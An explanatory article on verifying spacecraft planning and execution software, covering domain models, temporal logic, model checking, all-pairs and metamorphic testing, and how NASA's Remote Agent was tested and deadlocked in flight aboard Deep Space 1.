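# Verifying autonomous planners and executives: formal methods and scenario testing

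## What are planners and executives, and what would it mean to verify them?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing actions, and their order or timing, before a machine carries them out. A planner is a program that takes a starting state and one or more goals and returns a plan, a set of actions that should lead from the starting state to the goals. An executive is the program that carries out the plan. It sends commands to motors, heaters and cameras, compares the results with what should have happened, and reacts when something fails.

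Space agencies had a particular reason to want planners and executives on board. A radio signal can take up to 20 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, as Pecheur noted in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* (2000), and a rover that stops for instructions after every unexpected event will be idle for much of its mission.

The planner and the executive work in a loop. The planner receives the current state and the goals and returns a plan. The executive carries out the plan and repairs small failures. When it finishes the plan or meets a failure it cannot repair, it reports the new state and the planner starts again. Brat and Jonsson call this a plan-execute cycle in *Challenges in verification and validation of autonomous systems for space exploration*. Replanning is normal because plans rest on predictions, some of which will be wrong. Nau's lecture slides *Deterministic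 Representation and Acting* (2025) list common problems for an indoor robot: the gripper slips on a doorknob, a navigation error puts the robot in the wrong room, or somebody moves the object it was going to fetch.

### A general engine and a mission's own model

Many planners consist of a reasoning engine and a domain model. The engine is a general-purpose search program that isn't specific to any spacecraft. The domain model describes the actions available on a particular mission, what each action needs and changes, and the limits on resources such as power. In conventional flight software, a programmer decides in advance what should happen in each situation and writes the instructions. With a domain model, the programmer describes the spacecraft, and the engine derives the instructions from that description.

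Separating the engine from the model is attractive because the engine can be reused. In *Remote Agent Experiment*, Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000) expected later missions to keep their engines unchanged and write only new models. But a planning engine also needs heuristics, or rules of thumb, to decide which of a very large number of partial plans to try first. *The New Millennium Remote Agent* (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998) lists these heuristics, along with the domain model, among the things a programmer must supply for each application. So part of what steers the search changes from mission to mission even when the engine's code does not. Still, the split gives verifiers two separate things to check, and it is the basis for Pecheur's suggestion that mission developers could trust the engine much as C programmers trust their compiler.

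Remote Agent, built by NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory, was the first artificial-intelligence software to control an operational spacecraft. It flew on the probe Deep Space 1 between 17 and 21 May 1999. Its planner took 50 to 90 minutes to turn goals, such as running the ion engine for up to 12 hours, into a plan made up of high-level activities. Its executive broke those activities down into commands. A diagnosis program, Livingstone, monitored the commands, predicted from a model of the hardware what the sensors should show, and inferred the most likely failure when the readings disagreed. Bernard and colleagues describe a case in which the executive switches on the camera but the sensors do not show it as on. Livingstone infers a fault and proposes the least disruptive repair, perhaps repeating the command or resetting a device. If every repair fails, the executive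 drops the rest of the plan, puts the spacecraft into a standby state and requests a new plan that allows for the broken camera. The team injected four simulated faults during the flight, and by NASA JPL's account Remote Agent responded correctly to each.

### A rover with ten units of battery

A simple rover example shows what a domain model contains. The rover stands beside its lander with a cold camera and a full battery of 10 units, and its goal is to photograph a rock some way off. Driving between the lander and the rock uses 4 units, warming up the camera uses 1, and taking a picture uses 3. At least 2 units must always stay in reserve. In the notation that Nau teaches, each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can start, and effects, which list what it changes. Anything not listed in the effects stays the same.

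| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Drive from A to B | rover at A; battery at least 6 | rover at B; battery falls by 4 |
| Warm up camera | camera cold; battery at least 3 | camera warm; battery falls by 1 |
| Take picture | rover at rock; camera warm; battery at least 5 | picture taken; battery falls by 3 |

Each battery threshold is the cost of the action plus the reserve.

One valid plan is to drive to the rock, warm up the camera and take the picture. The battery goes from 10 to 6, then 5, then 2. Formally, γ(s, a) is the state that action a produces from state s, and it is undefined if the preconditions of a do not hold in s. A plan a₁, a₂, …, aₙ produces the states s₁ = γ(s₀, a₁), s₂ = γ(s₁, a₂) and so on. The plan is valid if all of these states exist and the last satisfies the goal. Warming up the camera before the drive is also valid, with the battery at 9, 5 and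 2. Adding a drive home after the picture makes the plan invalid, because the whole trip would use 12 units and the battery starts with 10.

Real domain models contain the same kind of entry, but in more detail. In the Deep Space 1 model that Muscettola and colleagues published, taking an image adds 140 to the power in use and requires a healthy camera and a spacecraft pointing in one fixed direction for the whole exposure. Activities in that model also have durations and overlap, which the toy rover example leaves out.

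### What there is to verify

Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, while validation means checking whether the specification is the right one. Pecheur summarizes the difference as "does things right" against "does the right things". For the rover, checking that no plan takes the battery below 2 units is verification. Checking whether 2 units are enough to keep the electronics alive through a Martian night is validation, and it can't be done by computing over the model.

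Many specifications make both questions visible. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report by specialists in formal methods and robotics, calls their form the assumption/guarantee style, in which the system guarantees certain things if certain others are true of the world. For example, if every drive uses at most 4 units, the battery never falls below 2. Mathematics can establish the whole conditional, but someone still has to measure the drives to check the assumption.

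Making exact claims about behaviour requires a few terms. A state is a complete list of values at one moment. Here, it includes the rover's position, whether the camera is warm, whether the picture exists, and the battery level. A transition is a step from one state to another. The initial states and the transitions together make up a transition system, and a run is a path through it. An invariant is a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach, such as "the battery holds at least 2 units".

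Temporal logic extends this to claims about whole runs, mostly using two operators. "Always P" means that P holds in every state of the run from now on. "Eventually P" means that P holds in some state, now or later. An engineer can combine them to require that always, if a process locks a resource, the process eventually releases it.

Both operators can be tried on the rover by hand. Only six states are reachable:

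- at the lander, camera cold, battery 10
- at the lander, camera warm, battery 9
- at the rock, camera cold, battery 6
- at the rock, camera warm, battery 5
- at the lander, camera cold, battery 2
- at the rock, camera warm, picture taken, battery 2

So "always, battery at least 2" is true of every run, but "eventually, picture taken" is not, because the rover can drive to the rock and straight back. It is then at the lander with a cold camera, 2 units of battery and no allowed action. The domain model permits this pointless trip, and the planner must avoid it. Knowing what is true of the model may therefore tell us little about the planner, and vice versa.

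### Five methods

Scenario testing runs the real software in chosen situations and judges each result. A test harness feeds the program a sequence of inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. For example, a tester might start the rover with 7 units instead of 10 and check that the planner reports the goal as unreachable. The method exercises the actual code, details included, but each test covers only one run. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues write in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) that testing can never establish that bad behaviour is absent.

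Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving or disproving that a program or model has a stated property, and model checking is the most automatic of the major ones. An engineer writes a verification model, a simplified description of the system in the tool's own language, which is separate from the domain model that a planner uses. The model checker starts in the initial states and follows every transition, recording the states it has visited so that it doesn't loop. If a state violates the property, the tool returns a counterexample, the sequence of steps that led there. For example, if someone typed 4 instead of 6 as the battery threshold for driving, a model checker would return a sequence in which the rover warms up, drives to the rock and drives back, leaving the battery at 1. Fisher and colleagues call the method "garbage-in, garbage-out", since a proof about a wrong model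 or a badly stated property is of very little use.

Theorem proving replaces the search with a logical proof, which a person constructs and a program called a proof assistant checks. One proof can cover infinitely many cases. The rover's proof is short. The battery starts with at least 2 units, and an action can start only if the battery holds at least 2 units more than the action uses, so at least 2 units remain afterward. By induction, this holds after any number of actions and for any size of battery. Proofs about real software are much longer and require experts, and a failed attempt does not produce a counterexample.

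Static analysis examines program code without running it, mostly for common faults such as reading past the end of an array or using a variable before it has a value. It needs little from the user, but it has no information about what the programmer intended, so it would not detect a function that is free of these faults but computes the wrong thing. Brat and Jonsson distinguish fast analysers, which may miss faults, from tools that guarantee coverage of all the code.

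Runtime verification attaches a monitor to the running system and checks the current run against a formal property. It works after deployment, when the other methods have finished, and it can trigger a safe response. However, it cannot prevent the violation it detects. If a monitor raises the alarm when the rover's battery reads 1 unit, the battery has already fallen too low.

The Farrell report compares eleven case studies, from space-debris capture to hospital triage. Simulation is among the techniques for eight of them, runtime verification for four and model checking for two. The workshop's organisers picked these cases for discussion, so the counts are not a survey of industry practice. They are consistent with the report's conclusion that the assurance of autonomous systems "remains unresolved".

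### Why the number of states explodes

The main obstacle to model checking is that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of parts. In general, k independent variables with n values each give nᵏ combinations. The rover has two positions, two camera conditions, two picture conditions and eleven battery levels from 0 to 10, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 11 = 88 conceivable states, six of them reachable. Adding a heater that can be on or off at any time without affecting anything else doubles both numbers. Twenty such switches multiply them by 2²⁰, a little over a million, giving about 92 million conceivable and 6.3 million reachable states. In 2000 Pecheur described systems with several million states as very large for the tools of the day, and twenty switches bring even the toy rover to that size.

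Engineers can shrink the verification model by leaving out whatever does not affect the property being checked, which here could include all twenty switches. They can also use symbolic model checkers, which represent a whole set of states with a logical formula. "Battery at least 2, heaters in any position" is then one short expression, where an explicit list would need millions of entries. Symbolic model checking works very well for some systems and badly for others, and in the worst case the formulas also grow exponentially.

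### How such a system can fail

A planner may fail to return a plan in time. A planner is complete if it finds a plan whenever the domain model allows one, and it converges if it returns a plan within the time allotted. Planning problems are hard enough that practical engines rely on heuristics, and they may miss a plan that exists or find it too late to be useful.

A planner may also return a plan that breaks the requirements. A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid according to the domain model. A bug in the engine can make it unsound, but even a sound planner can return a bad plan if the model is wrong. With the mistyped threshold of 4, for example, it could return a plan that uses some of the reserve.

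The executive may also carry out a good plan wrongly. It might take the picture before the camera is warm, or fail to detect that a command had no effect.

The remaining failure is a domain model that misdescribes the world. Suppose the ground is soft and the drive actually uses 5 units. The planner is sound, the plan is valid, and the executive follows it exactly, but the rover still ends the day with 1 unit. Brat and Jonsson raise the same worry about the assumptions about hardware that are built into device controllers. They argue that a high-fidelity testbed doesn't solve the problem, because someone must then validate the testbed, and that field trials are ultimately unavoidable.

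Autonomous systems are harder to test than conventional flight software. On a conventional spacecraft, ground operators start each command sequence, and testers can start each one through the same channel. An autonomous system closes its control loops on board, and its next action depends on how it interprets its sensor data. To test a particular behaviour, testers therefore have to create the conditions that trigger it. There are also more situations to test. Human controllers used to decide how to respond to an unusual combination of events when it occurred, but autonomous software implicitly contains a response to every combination, and a test suite covers only a small fraction of them.

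An executive can pass a test and later fail on the same inputs, because it runs several threads, parts of a program that execute side by side, and the operating system decides which one advances at each moment. Suppose the rover is at the rock with a cold camera and 6 units of battery. One thread is due to drive the rover home and another to warm up the camera. If the driving thread checks the battery and uses its 4 units before the other checks, the warm-up thread finds 2 units left and does not start. If both check before either uses any power, both read 6 units and proceed, and the battery falls to 1. Two threads of only ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a single test run exercises one of them. Remote Agent's executive had a timing error of this general kind. A year of testing did not trigger the error, but it halted the software within hours of Remote Agent taking control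 of Deep Space 1.

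## How much can scenario testing show about a planner?

The executive on board Deep Space 1 began carrying out each plan from Remote Agent's planner before any engineer could review it, so the team had to find the planner's mistakes on the ground. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes how they did this and what they thought they had probably missed.

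Ideally, the team would have proved the planner correct. Every plan is correct if the domain model entails the mission's requirements and the engine enforces the model. But the team judged that the first condition, though provable for some requirements, is almost certainly undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm could settle every case. So they ran the planner on 289 inputs selected from billions of possible ones, which was all they had time for, and checked the results.

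### Describing the inputs

The planner received the goals, the state of the spacecraft, a start time for the plan, a seed for its random choices, and a minimum duration for activities. During its search, it also called the onboard navigation software, which supplied goals for photographing asteroids and running the engine, and the onboard attitude-control software, which calculated how long each turn would take.

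The team described all this with 20 parameters and chose between two and ten values for each. Here are five of them:

| Parameter | Values tested |
|---|---|
| Camera switch at the start | off, ready |
| Direction the spacecraft faces at the start | thrusting, imaging, Earth |
| Pictures per asteroid | 3, 4, 5 |
| Length of a navigation window | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 hours |
| Duration of a turn | 30, 120, 300, 400, 600, 1,200 seconds |

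Several parameters, such as the start time, had an enormous range. For these, a test engineer who knew the domain model picked either values that looked like important boundaries or a high, a middle and a low value. Smith and colleagues call this selection ad hoc and say it undoubtedly left gaps.

The goals came mostly from a mission profile, a file listing everything the experiment was supposed to achieve. The team had a 12-hour baseline profile with one navigation goal and no thrusting, and a six-day baseline profile with every type of goal. The testers wrote variations of both by hand, changing the parts that seemed least settled. This gave them high confidence in the planner on inputs close to the baselines, but very low confidence on any others. They thought the risk acceptable because space missions usually fix their baseline well before operations begin.

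### All-values and all-pairs

The chosen values alone gave roughly 30 billion combinations, some of them impossible. The team used two methods to pick a manageable number to test.

All-values testing starts from a baseline case that is known to work and changes one parameter at a time until every value has appeared once. If there are n parameters and parameter i has vᵢ values, the number of cases is

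1 + Σ(vᵢ − 1)

The 1 counts the baseline case, and each parameter adds one case for each of its other values. A failure is easy to diagnose because only one parameter differs from the baseline.

All-pairs testing requires that, for any two parameters, every combination of their values appears in at least one case. A single case with 20 parameters covers 190 pairs. The number of cases is proportional to (v/2) log₂ k for k parameters with v values each, so doubling the number of parameters adds only a fixed number of cases. Twenty yes/no parameters have over a million combinations, but all-values testing needs only 21 cases for them and all-pairs testing needs 8. Each all-pairs case differs from the baseline in several ways, however, so the tester may struggle to see which difference caused a failure. Partly for this reason, the Remote Agent team used both sets. When an all-pairs case failed,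 they first suspected any bug that an all-values case with the same parameter value had already exposed.

It's easy to work through a small example by hand. Take three yes/no parameters and write each case as three digits. The four cases 000, 011, 101 and 110 cover every pair:

| Parameters | 000 | 011 | 101 | 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
| First and third | 00 | 01 | 11 | 10 |
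| Second and third | 00 | 11 | 01 | 10 |

Each row contains 00, 01, 10 and 11. But a fault that occurs only at 111 would go undetected, because 111 is not one of the four cases. All-values testing from the baseline 000 would miss it too, since its cases are 000, 100, 010 and 001.

Remote Agent's planner had a fault that depended on three values: the time needed to start the ion engine, the time until the next navigation window, and the duration of the turn from the thrusting direction to the first asteroid. To see how such values can interact, suppose the planner fails whenever the startup and the turn together take longer than the time until the window. Each takes either 10 or 30 minutes, and the window opens in either 50 or 70 minutes. The planner then fails only when the startup and turn are both slow and the window is early, because 30 + 30 is more than 50.

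All-pairs testing missed the real fault, which the team found by luck while integrating the software. Smith and colleagues point out that an equation relating the three times would have identified exactly which values to test. But their test generator used only the list of parameters, without any information about how the domain model connected them.

### Deciding whether a plan is right

A test also needs an oracle, a procedure that decides whether the result is correct. Remote Agent's testers had two. The first checked for convergence and passed a case if the planner returned a plan within the time limit.

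The second checked the plan itself. It loaded the plan into a database and compared it with statements in first-order logic, which can express "for every" and "there exists". For example, Bernard and colleagues mention a rule that the camera must point at an asteroid in order to photograph it. In logic this could be

∀i [Image(i) → ∃p (Pointing(p) ∧ Contains(p, i))]

or, in English, "for every imaging activity there is a pointing activity that lasts throughout it".

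The statements came from two sources. A program translated some of them from the constraints in the domain model, and a plan that broke one of these showed that the engine was failing to enforce its own model. These statements couldn't catch errors in the constraints themselves, so the planning team also wrote a small set of separate requirements, which spacecraft engineers reviewed in English. A plan that obeyed the model but broke one of these requirements pointed to an error in the model. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the requirements might be incomplete, and that the English the engineers approved might not match the logic that the program checked.

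Neither oracle could explain a failure. When a plan was incorrect, the oracle identified the incorrect part, and reviewing these failures took two or three days in a typical cycle. When there was no plan, the tester had to look for excessive backtracking in the record of the planner's search, or compare that record with one from a similar case that had worked. This analysis took eight to ten days.

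A full cycle of 289 cases took about six work-weeks. (The all-pairs set had 126 cases, the all-values set 119 and a further set for interfaces 22, which makes 267. The paper does not account for the difference.) Running the cases and the oracles took only 0.1 work-weeks. About half of the effort went into updating and debugging the tests, because at least one of the planner's interfaces changed with every release, sometimes without notice. An outdated test might wrongly pass or fail the planner. New releases came every six to eight weeks, so the testers had little time for more cases.

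### What the tests found

The team counted the bugs by type and by the method that exposed them:

| Type of bug | All-values | Added by all-pairs | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Plan correctness | 37 | 5 | 9 |
| Interfaces | 25 | 3 | 24 |
| Engine | 22 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 |

The last column includes the 22 interface tests and bugs that developers noticed in the course of other work.

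All-values and all-pairs testing together caught 74 of the 84 known convergence and correctness bugs, or 88%, but only about half of the interface and engine bugs. This is probably because the 20 parameters described planning problems, and many interface and engine bugs have little to do with the problem the planner is solving.

All-pairs testing was most useful for convergence, where it added 12 bugs to the 20 that all-values testing had found. Smith and colleagues suggest that a convergence failure often requires several constraints to interact, so changing one value at a time is less likely to cause it. They also infer from the totals that returns diminish quickly, and that testing all triples would add even fewer bugs. That may be right, but the evidence comes from one planner on one mission. The inference is also a little circular, since a bug that only a triple can trigger is counted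 only if someone happens to find it.

The 88% has a similar problem, because it is a share of the bugs people found, and nobody knows how many they missed. Smith and colleagues suggest planting faults and counting how many each method catches, which would at least give a known total.

### The mission profile changes

In March 1999, two months before the Remote Agent experiment, the managers of Deep Space 1, worried about thermal effects, told the team not to switch off the camera. They also limited thrusting to about 12 hours, to keep the spacecraft on course for an asteroid encounter in July. The original six-day profile involved switching the camera off three times and thrusting for about four days, so the team replaced it with a two-day profile, as Nayak, Bernard and colleagues recount in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*.

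The switch from a six-day profile to a two-day one was the late baseline change to which Smith and colleagues' approach to testing was most vulnerable. The six-day profile had slack between activities, so the planner could usually fit in a new activity without undoing its earlier choices. The two-day profile had almost no slack, so the planner had to backtrack more and sometimes ran out of time. Smith and colleagues write at one point that the new profile exposed no new bugs, and at another that it caused new convergence failures. Perhaps they didn't count a timeout as a bug if the engine was working as designed, but a timeout still leaves the spacecraft without a plan.

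The formal tests had also assumed that a turn takes at most 20 minutes, but real turns could take over an hour. Nayak and colleagues counted 211 problem reports for the planner during 1998, most of them from the formal tests. In 1999, problems found outside those tests led to another 22 change requests. In the vast majority of these, the planner was operating correctly but could not find a plan in time.

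It was too late to repeat the whole campaign around the new profile, so the team concentrated on the time at which the planner might have to replan after a fault. They worked out by hand 25 boundary times at which the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 cases at, near and between them. These tests exposed two new bugs. They also let the team calculate that the planner would fail to find a plan for about 0.5% of all possible start times, and the team prepared procedures for that failure.

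The 0.5% is more informative than a pass rate from the main campaign. The plan keeps the same structure between two boundary times, so one case can reasonably stand for a whole interval of start times. But the 0.5% describes only one parameter.

By this stage the Remote Agent team often left known bugs unfixed, because any fix meant testing the software again. It was sometimes safer to fly the old code and arrange the scenario so that the bug could not occur. A review board rejected 18 of 66 requested changes, including 6 of the last 10.

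The planner showed no faults in flight, although the executive did. The planner's first search took a path that the team had never seen on the ground, because the file of asteroid goals on the spacecraft differed from the one on the testbed. The planner correctly solved a slightly different problem from the one the team had tested.

### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose that a planner fails on a fraction p of the requests it will receive in operation, and that testers draw n requests independently from the same mix. The chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

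p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

If a planner passes all n tests, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on its failure rate, because with any higher rate it would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. For 289 tests, the bound is about 1%.

The upper bound on a planner's failure rate falls slowly as it passes more tests. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 tests without a failure, and showing one below one in a billion takes 3 billion. At ten tests per working day, one tester would need over a million years to run 3 billion.

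Whether 1% is good enough depends on the kind of failure. If Remote Agent's planner returned no plan, the spacecraft could wait indefinitely in a safe idle state, but an incorrect plan could do more harm.

The Remote Agent tests don't support the 1% bound. The team chose the cases deliberately, and each all-values case shared all but one of its parameter values with the baseline, so the cases were neither independent nor representative. Tests with turns of up to 20 minutes, however many the team ran, could not show how the planner would handle an hour-long turn. The planner had also failed many of the cases before the team fixed it. Passing them afterwards shows that the fixes worked, but software repaired until it passes a fixed set of tests will probably do better on that set than on new problems. The true failure rate could have been above or below 1%, and Smith and colleagues say they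 had no objective measure of it.

Testers can partly correct for a mix of test inputs that differs from the mix in operation. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes dividing the inputs into classes and weighting each class by how often it should occur in operation. Suppose half of the tests involve long turns and 4% of those fail, while the other half all pass. The raw failure rate is 2%. If only 10% of real requests involve long turns, the weighted rate is 0.4%. But someone has to estimate the 10%, and for a new kind of spacecraft there may be no data to base it on.

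Proof can also reduce the number of tests needed. If a proof covers all inputs except a region that contains a fraction w of real requests, and the failure rate in that region is p, the overall failure rate is w × p. With a proof for 99% of requests and 289 random tests from the remaining 1%, all passed, the upper bound on the overall failure rate falls from 1% to about 0.01%. This calculation again assumes that the testers know the mix of requests exactly.

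### Coverage of a domain model

Smith and colleagues thought that planner testing badly needed a formal measure of coverage. Such a measure divides inputs into classes that should produce similar behaviour, and a test suite has full coverage if it includes at least one input from each class. For ordinary programs, testers often count the lines or branches of code that their tests execute. For a planner, Smith and colleagues suggested counting the constraints in the domain model that the resulting plans exercise. They also suggested looking for goals that compete. If goals A and B both use power, the tests should include too many As, too many Bs, and too many of both together. (Planning researchers also use "coverage" for the number of benchmark problems that a planner solves, as in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025). That is a different quantity.)

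Raimondi, Pecheur and Brat (2009), in *PDVer, a Tool to Verify PDDL Planning Domains*, developed a coverage measure based on flight rules, the safety conditions that a mission imposes. They had observed that engineers at NASA Ames checked domain models against these rules by hand, with no guarantee of coverage. They started from a standard for critical aircraft software, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the decision "a or b", three cases are enough: only a is true, only b is true, and neither is true.

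They extended this to rules about whole plans. Take the rule that whenever the rover is moving, its instruments are stored. A plan in which the rover never moves satisfies the rule but tells us very little. Under their definition, a good test of a condition is a plan that obeys the rule but would break it if that condition alone were different. This gives two tests here:

- a plan in which the rover at some point stands still with its instruments out, so that moving would break the rule
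- a plan in which the rover at some point moves with its instruments stored, so that having them out would break the rule

PDVer turns each test into an extra goal for the planner. If the planner finds a plan, the domain model allows the situation and the test has covered it. The engineer can also request a plan that breaks the rule, and any plan the planner returns reveals an error in the model.

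The method's weakness is that when the planner finds no plan, the reason is unclear. The model may not allow the requested situation, or the planner may be incomplete and have missed a plan that exists. This matters most when the engineer has requested forbidden behaviour, because an incomplete planner can then make a dangerous model look safe.

### Automated scenario search

The Remote Agent team considered testing a much wider range of goals. They calculated that allowing up to three goals of each type would take 140 parameters but, with three values for each, only 175 all-pairs cases. But many of these cases would contain impossible goals. Someone would have to separate cases with no solution from those where the planner had failed, and deciding whether an arbitrary set of goals is achievable is at least as hard as planning.

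Recent tools automate part of scenario testing. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) runs a separate search on each generated task. If the search finds a solution and the system under test does not, the task was possible and the system is at fault. The search has a depth limit, so its failure does not prove a task is impossible. *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning* (2026) uses a large language model to write programs that generate planning problems. A logic solver checks the problems against constraints and, when a problem fails, returns the conflicting facts so the language model can correct its program.

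Other tools search for scenarios that the system handles badly. Many test policies, which are programs that choose the next action directly from the current state and are often trained by machine learning. In *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing*, Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues (2024) generate test states with random walks biased towards states where the policy performs poorly.

Sophisticated search guidance does not clearly beat simpler methods. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) repeated experiments on a tool that uses coverage to guide its search. Contrary to the original results, the tool did better without coverage guidance in three of four cases. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) compared random testing with a structured search on a robot arm, counting both failures to plan and plans that violated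 the task. Random testing recorded slightly more failures, though the comparison rests on a single run. Neither study involved a planner like Remote Agent's, but both give reason to doubt that a better coverage measure will necessarily find more bugs. If testers draw random tests from the operating mix, a run with no failures also supports the 3/n bound, which a search that favours difficult cases cannot do.

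### Testing without knowing the right answer

Remote Agent's oracles could not check whether a better plan existed, or whether a planner that returned nothing had missed a valid plan. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by running the program on two related inputs and comparing the results. Suppose the toy rover's planner finds a plan when the rover has 10 units of charge. It should also find one when the rover has 12, because extra charge never prevents an action. If it doesn't, the tester knows the planner has missed a plan without having to work out what that plan is.

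Metamorphic testing can also expose wasteful plans. In *Mutation Guided Metamorphic Testing of Optimality in AI Planning*, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues (2024) used it to test the optimality of AI planners, noting that earlier research had concentrated on soundness and completeness. *Metamorphic Testing of an Autonomous Delivery Robots Scheduler* (2024) used it to assess Panasonic's program for assigning orders to a fleet of delivery robots in a Japanese town.

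In *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested four learned planners that guide a robot through simulated homes. They made four kinds of change: adding a detour, replacing one action with an unrelated one, tightening the conditions for success, and altering irrelevant details such as the lighting. None of these should make the route shorter, but on average the route became shorter in 31.9% of tests. In one case a robot took 367 steps to reach a toilet, but only 113 when the testers first sent it towards something else.

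The 31.9% figure may include decisions that were not mistakes. A robot that has not yet seen the whole house may reasonably search the wrong room first, and a detour may happen to take it past the target. The tests prove that a shorter route existed, but they don't show whether the robot had enough information to choose it.

This objection is weaker for planners that receive a complete map. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Fuzzing for Multi-Agent Path Finding Algorithms*, tested four programs that plan routes for many robots at once, as in a warehouse. They altered maps and robot positions together and checked that each new scenario was feasible. With 100 robots on a large grid, they found more than 400 cases for each program in which the solution was over 25% worse than it could have been. They also found 37 scenarios that one of the strongest programs, LaCAM*, could not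 solve even with 30 seconds of parallel computation. Because the method searches for difficult scenarios, a warehouse operator can't use these counts to estimate how often a program will fail on an ordinary day.

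## What can model checking find in an executive that testing misses?

A race condition occurs when a program's result depends on which of two threads reaches some point first, as with the rover's drive and camera warm-up. It can cause a deadlock, in which each thread waits for an event that only the other can produce, so neither continues. A test run tries only one order of the threads, whereas a model checker tries every order its model allows.

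In 1997, two years before Remote Agent flew, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center applied a model checker to part of the executive. In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe that study and a second one they carried out just after the flight.

### The lock table and the daemon

The 1997 study covered the executive's core services, the layer that runs many tasks at once. A task often needs some condition to hold while it works. For example, a task that takes pictures needs the camera to be on, but another task may need to switch it off. To prevent such conflicts, each task must lock a condition in a shared table before bringing it about.

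A locked condition can still fail, because hardware fails. The executive keeps a database of everything that currently holds on the spacecraft. If a task has locked and achieved a condition but the database no longer lists it, the condition is broken. A daemon, a program that runs in the background, looks for broken conditions by comparing the lock table with the database. The daemon is usually asleep, doing nothing until a signal wakes it. Any change to the table or the database sends that signal.

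The group checked two properties:

- **Release:** every task releases all of its locks before it terminates.
- **Abort:** if a locked condition breaks, every task that relies on it eventually terminates, either by itself or because the daemon aborts it.

They wrote the release property as an assertion at the end of each task, a statement that must be true whenever a run gets there. The abort property needed temporal logic:

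always (condition broken → eventually tasks informed)

A violation of either could do lasting harm. A task that ended without releasing the camera could leave it locked for the rest of the mission, and a task that was never notified of a broken condition might keep taking pictures with a camera that was off.

### From 3,000 lines to 500

The group used SPIN, a model checker for programs made of several interacting processes. The executive was written in Lisp, which SPIN can't read, so they rewrote the relevant code by hand in SPIN's language, Promela. This reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line verification model. They kept the operations on the lock table, left out most other details, and included only a few tasks and conditions so that SPIN could search every state.

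The modellers used their judgement to decide what to leave out, before they had settled on the properties to check, and did not prove that every error in the Lisp would also appear in the model. A search that found no errors would therefore have been weak evidence that the Lisp was correct. A counterexample is easier to trust, because a programmer can follow its steps through the original code. All the errors found in the model turned out to be in the Lisp as well.

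Model checking found five problems. One violated the release property, three violated the abort property, and the fifth made some code run twice, which was inefficient but harmless. The searches typically visited 3,000 to 200,000 states and took 0.5 to 20 seconds.

### An event at the wrong moment

One of the abort errors was in the daemon, which runs in a loop, checking the lock table, repairing anything inconsistent, and going back to sleep. If something changes while the daemon is still checking, a wake-up signal has no effect, so the executive also keeps a count of events. Before sleeping, the daemon compares the current count with the one it stored on its last round. If they differ, it runs the loop again.

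This comparison leaves a small gap. Here is the order of steps that SPIN found, with invented counts:

| Step | Daemon | Rest of the system | Event count | Count the daemon remembers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the lock table and finds it consistent | | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | Compares the counts and finds no new event | | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | | The camera fails, the count rises, and the wake-up signal goes out | 8 | 7 |
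| 4 | Goes to sleep | | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | Stays asleep | Tasks go on relying on the camera | 8 | 7 |

At step 3 the daemon has completed the comparison that sends it to sleep, but it is not yet asleep. The signal therefore can't affect the comparison or wake the daemon.

The next change on the spacecraft would wake the daemon, which would find the broken camera. But nothing guarantees another change, so the "eventually" in the abort property fails. Such a fault is hard to notice in testing, perhaps because on a busy spacecraft another event would probably arrive soon, and the only symptom would be a short delay.

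The group's remedy was to put the comparison and the wait in a critical section, a stretch of code that other threads cannot interrupt. An event can then arrive only before the comparison or after the daemon has fallen asleep. If it arrives before, the counts are 8 and 7 and the daemon goes round again. If it arrives after, the signal wakes the daemon. Step 3 can no longer fall between steps 2 and 4. (The daemon has to leave the critical section at the instant it falls asleep, or no other thread could ever send the signal.)

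The release error also depended on the timing of an interruption. The programmers had protected a task's code so that the task would still release its locks if the daemon interrupted it, but they had not protected the releasing code itself. If the locked condition broke just as the task was about to release its lock, the daemon's interrupt ended the task with the lock still in the table.

Havelund and colleagues report that the executive's programmers thought they would probably not have found these errors otherwise and that the study had exposed a major design flaw.

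### The deadlock in flight

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. According to Bernard, Gamble and colleagues' *Remote Agent Experiment DS1 Technology Validation Report*, engineers noticed at about seven the next morning that it had not switched off the ion engine on schedule. The spacecraft and the rest of Remote Agent were healthy, but the executive had stopped carrying out the plan. The team sent low-level commands to find out more, then ended the run with about 70% of the experiment's objectives complete. They had found the cause by late afternoon.

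Two threads were signalling each other. The first waited for event 1, did some work and signalled event 2. The second could signal event 1 only after receiving event 2. Like the daemon, the first thread compared event counts before each wait, with no critical section around the two steps. During the flight, event 1 arrived between the comparison and the wait. The first thread missed it and so never signalled event 2, and the second thread waited for event 2 indefinitely. A later event could have woken the daemon, but the only thread that could signal event 1 again was itself waiting.

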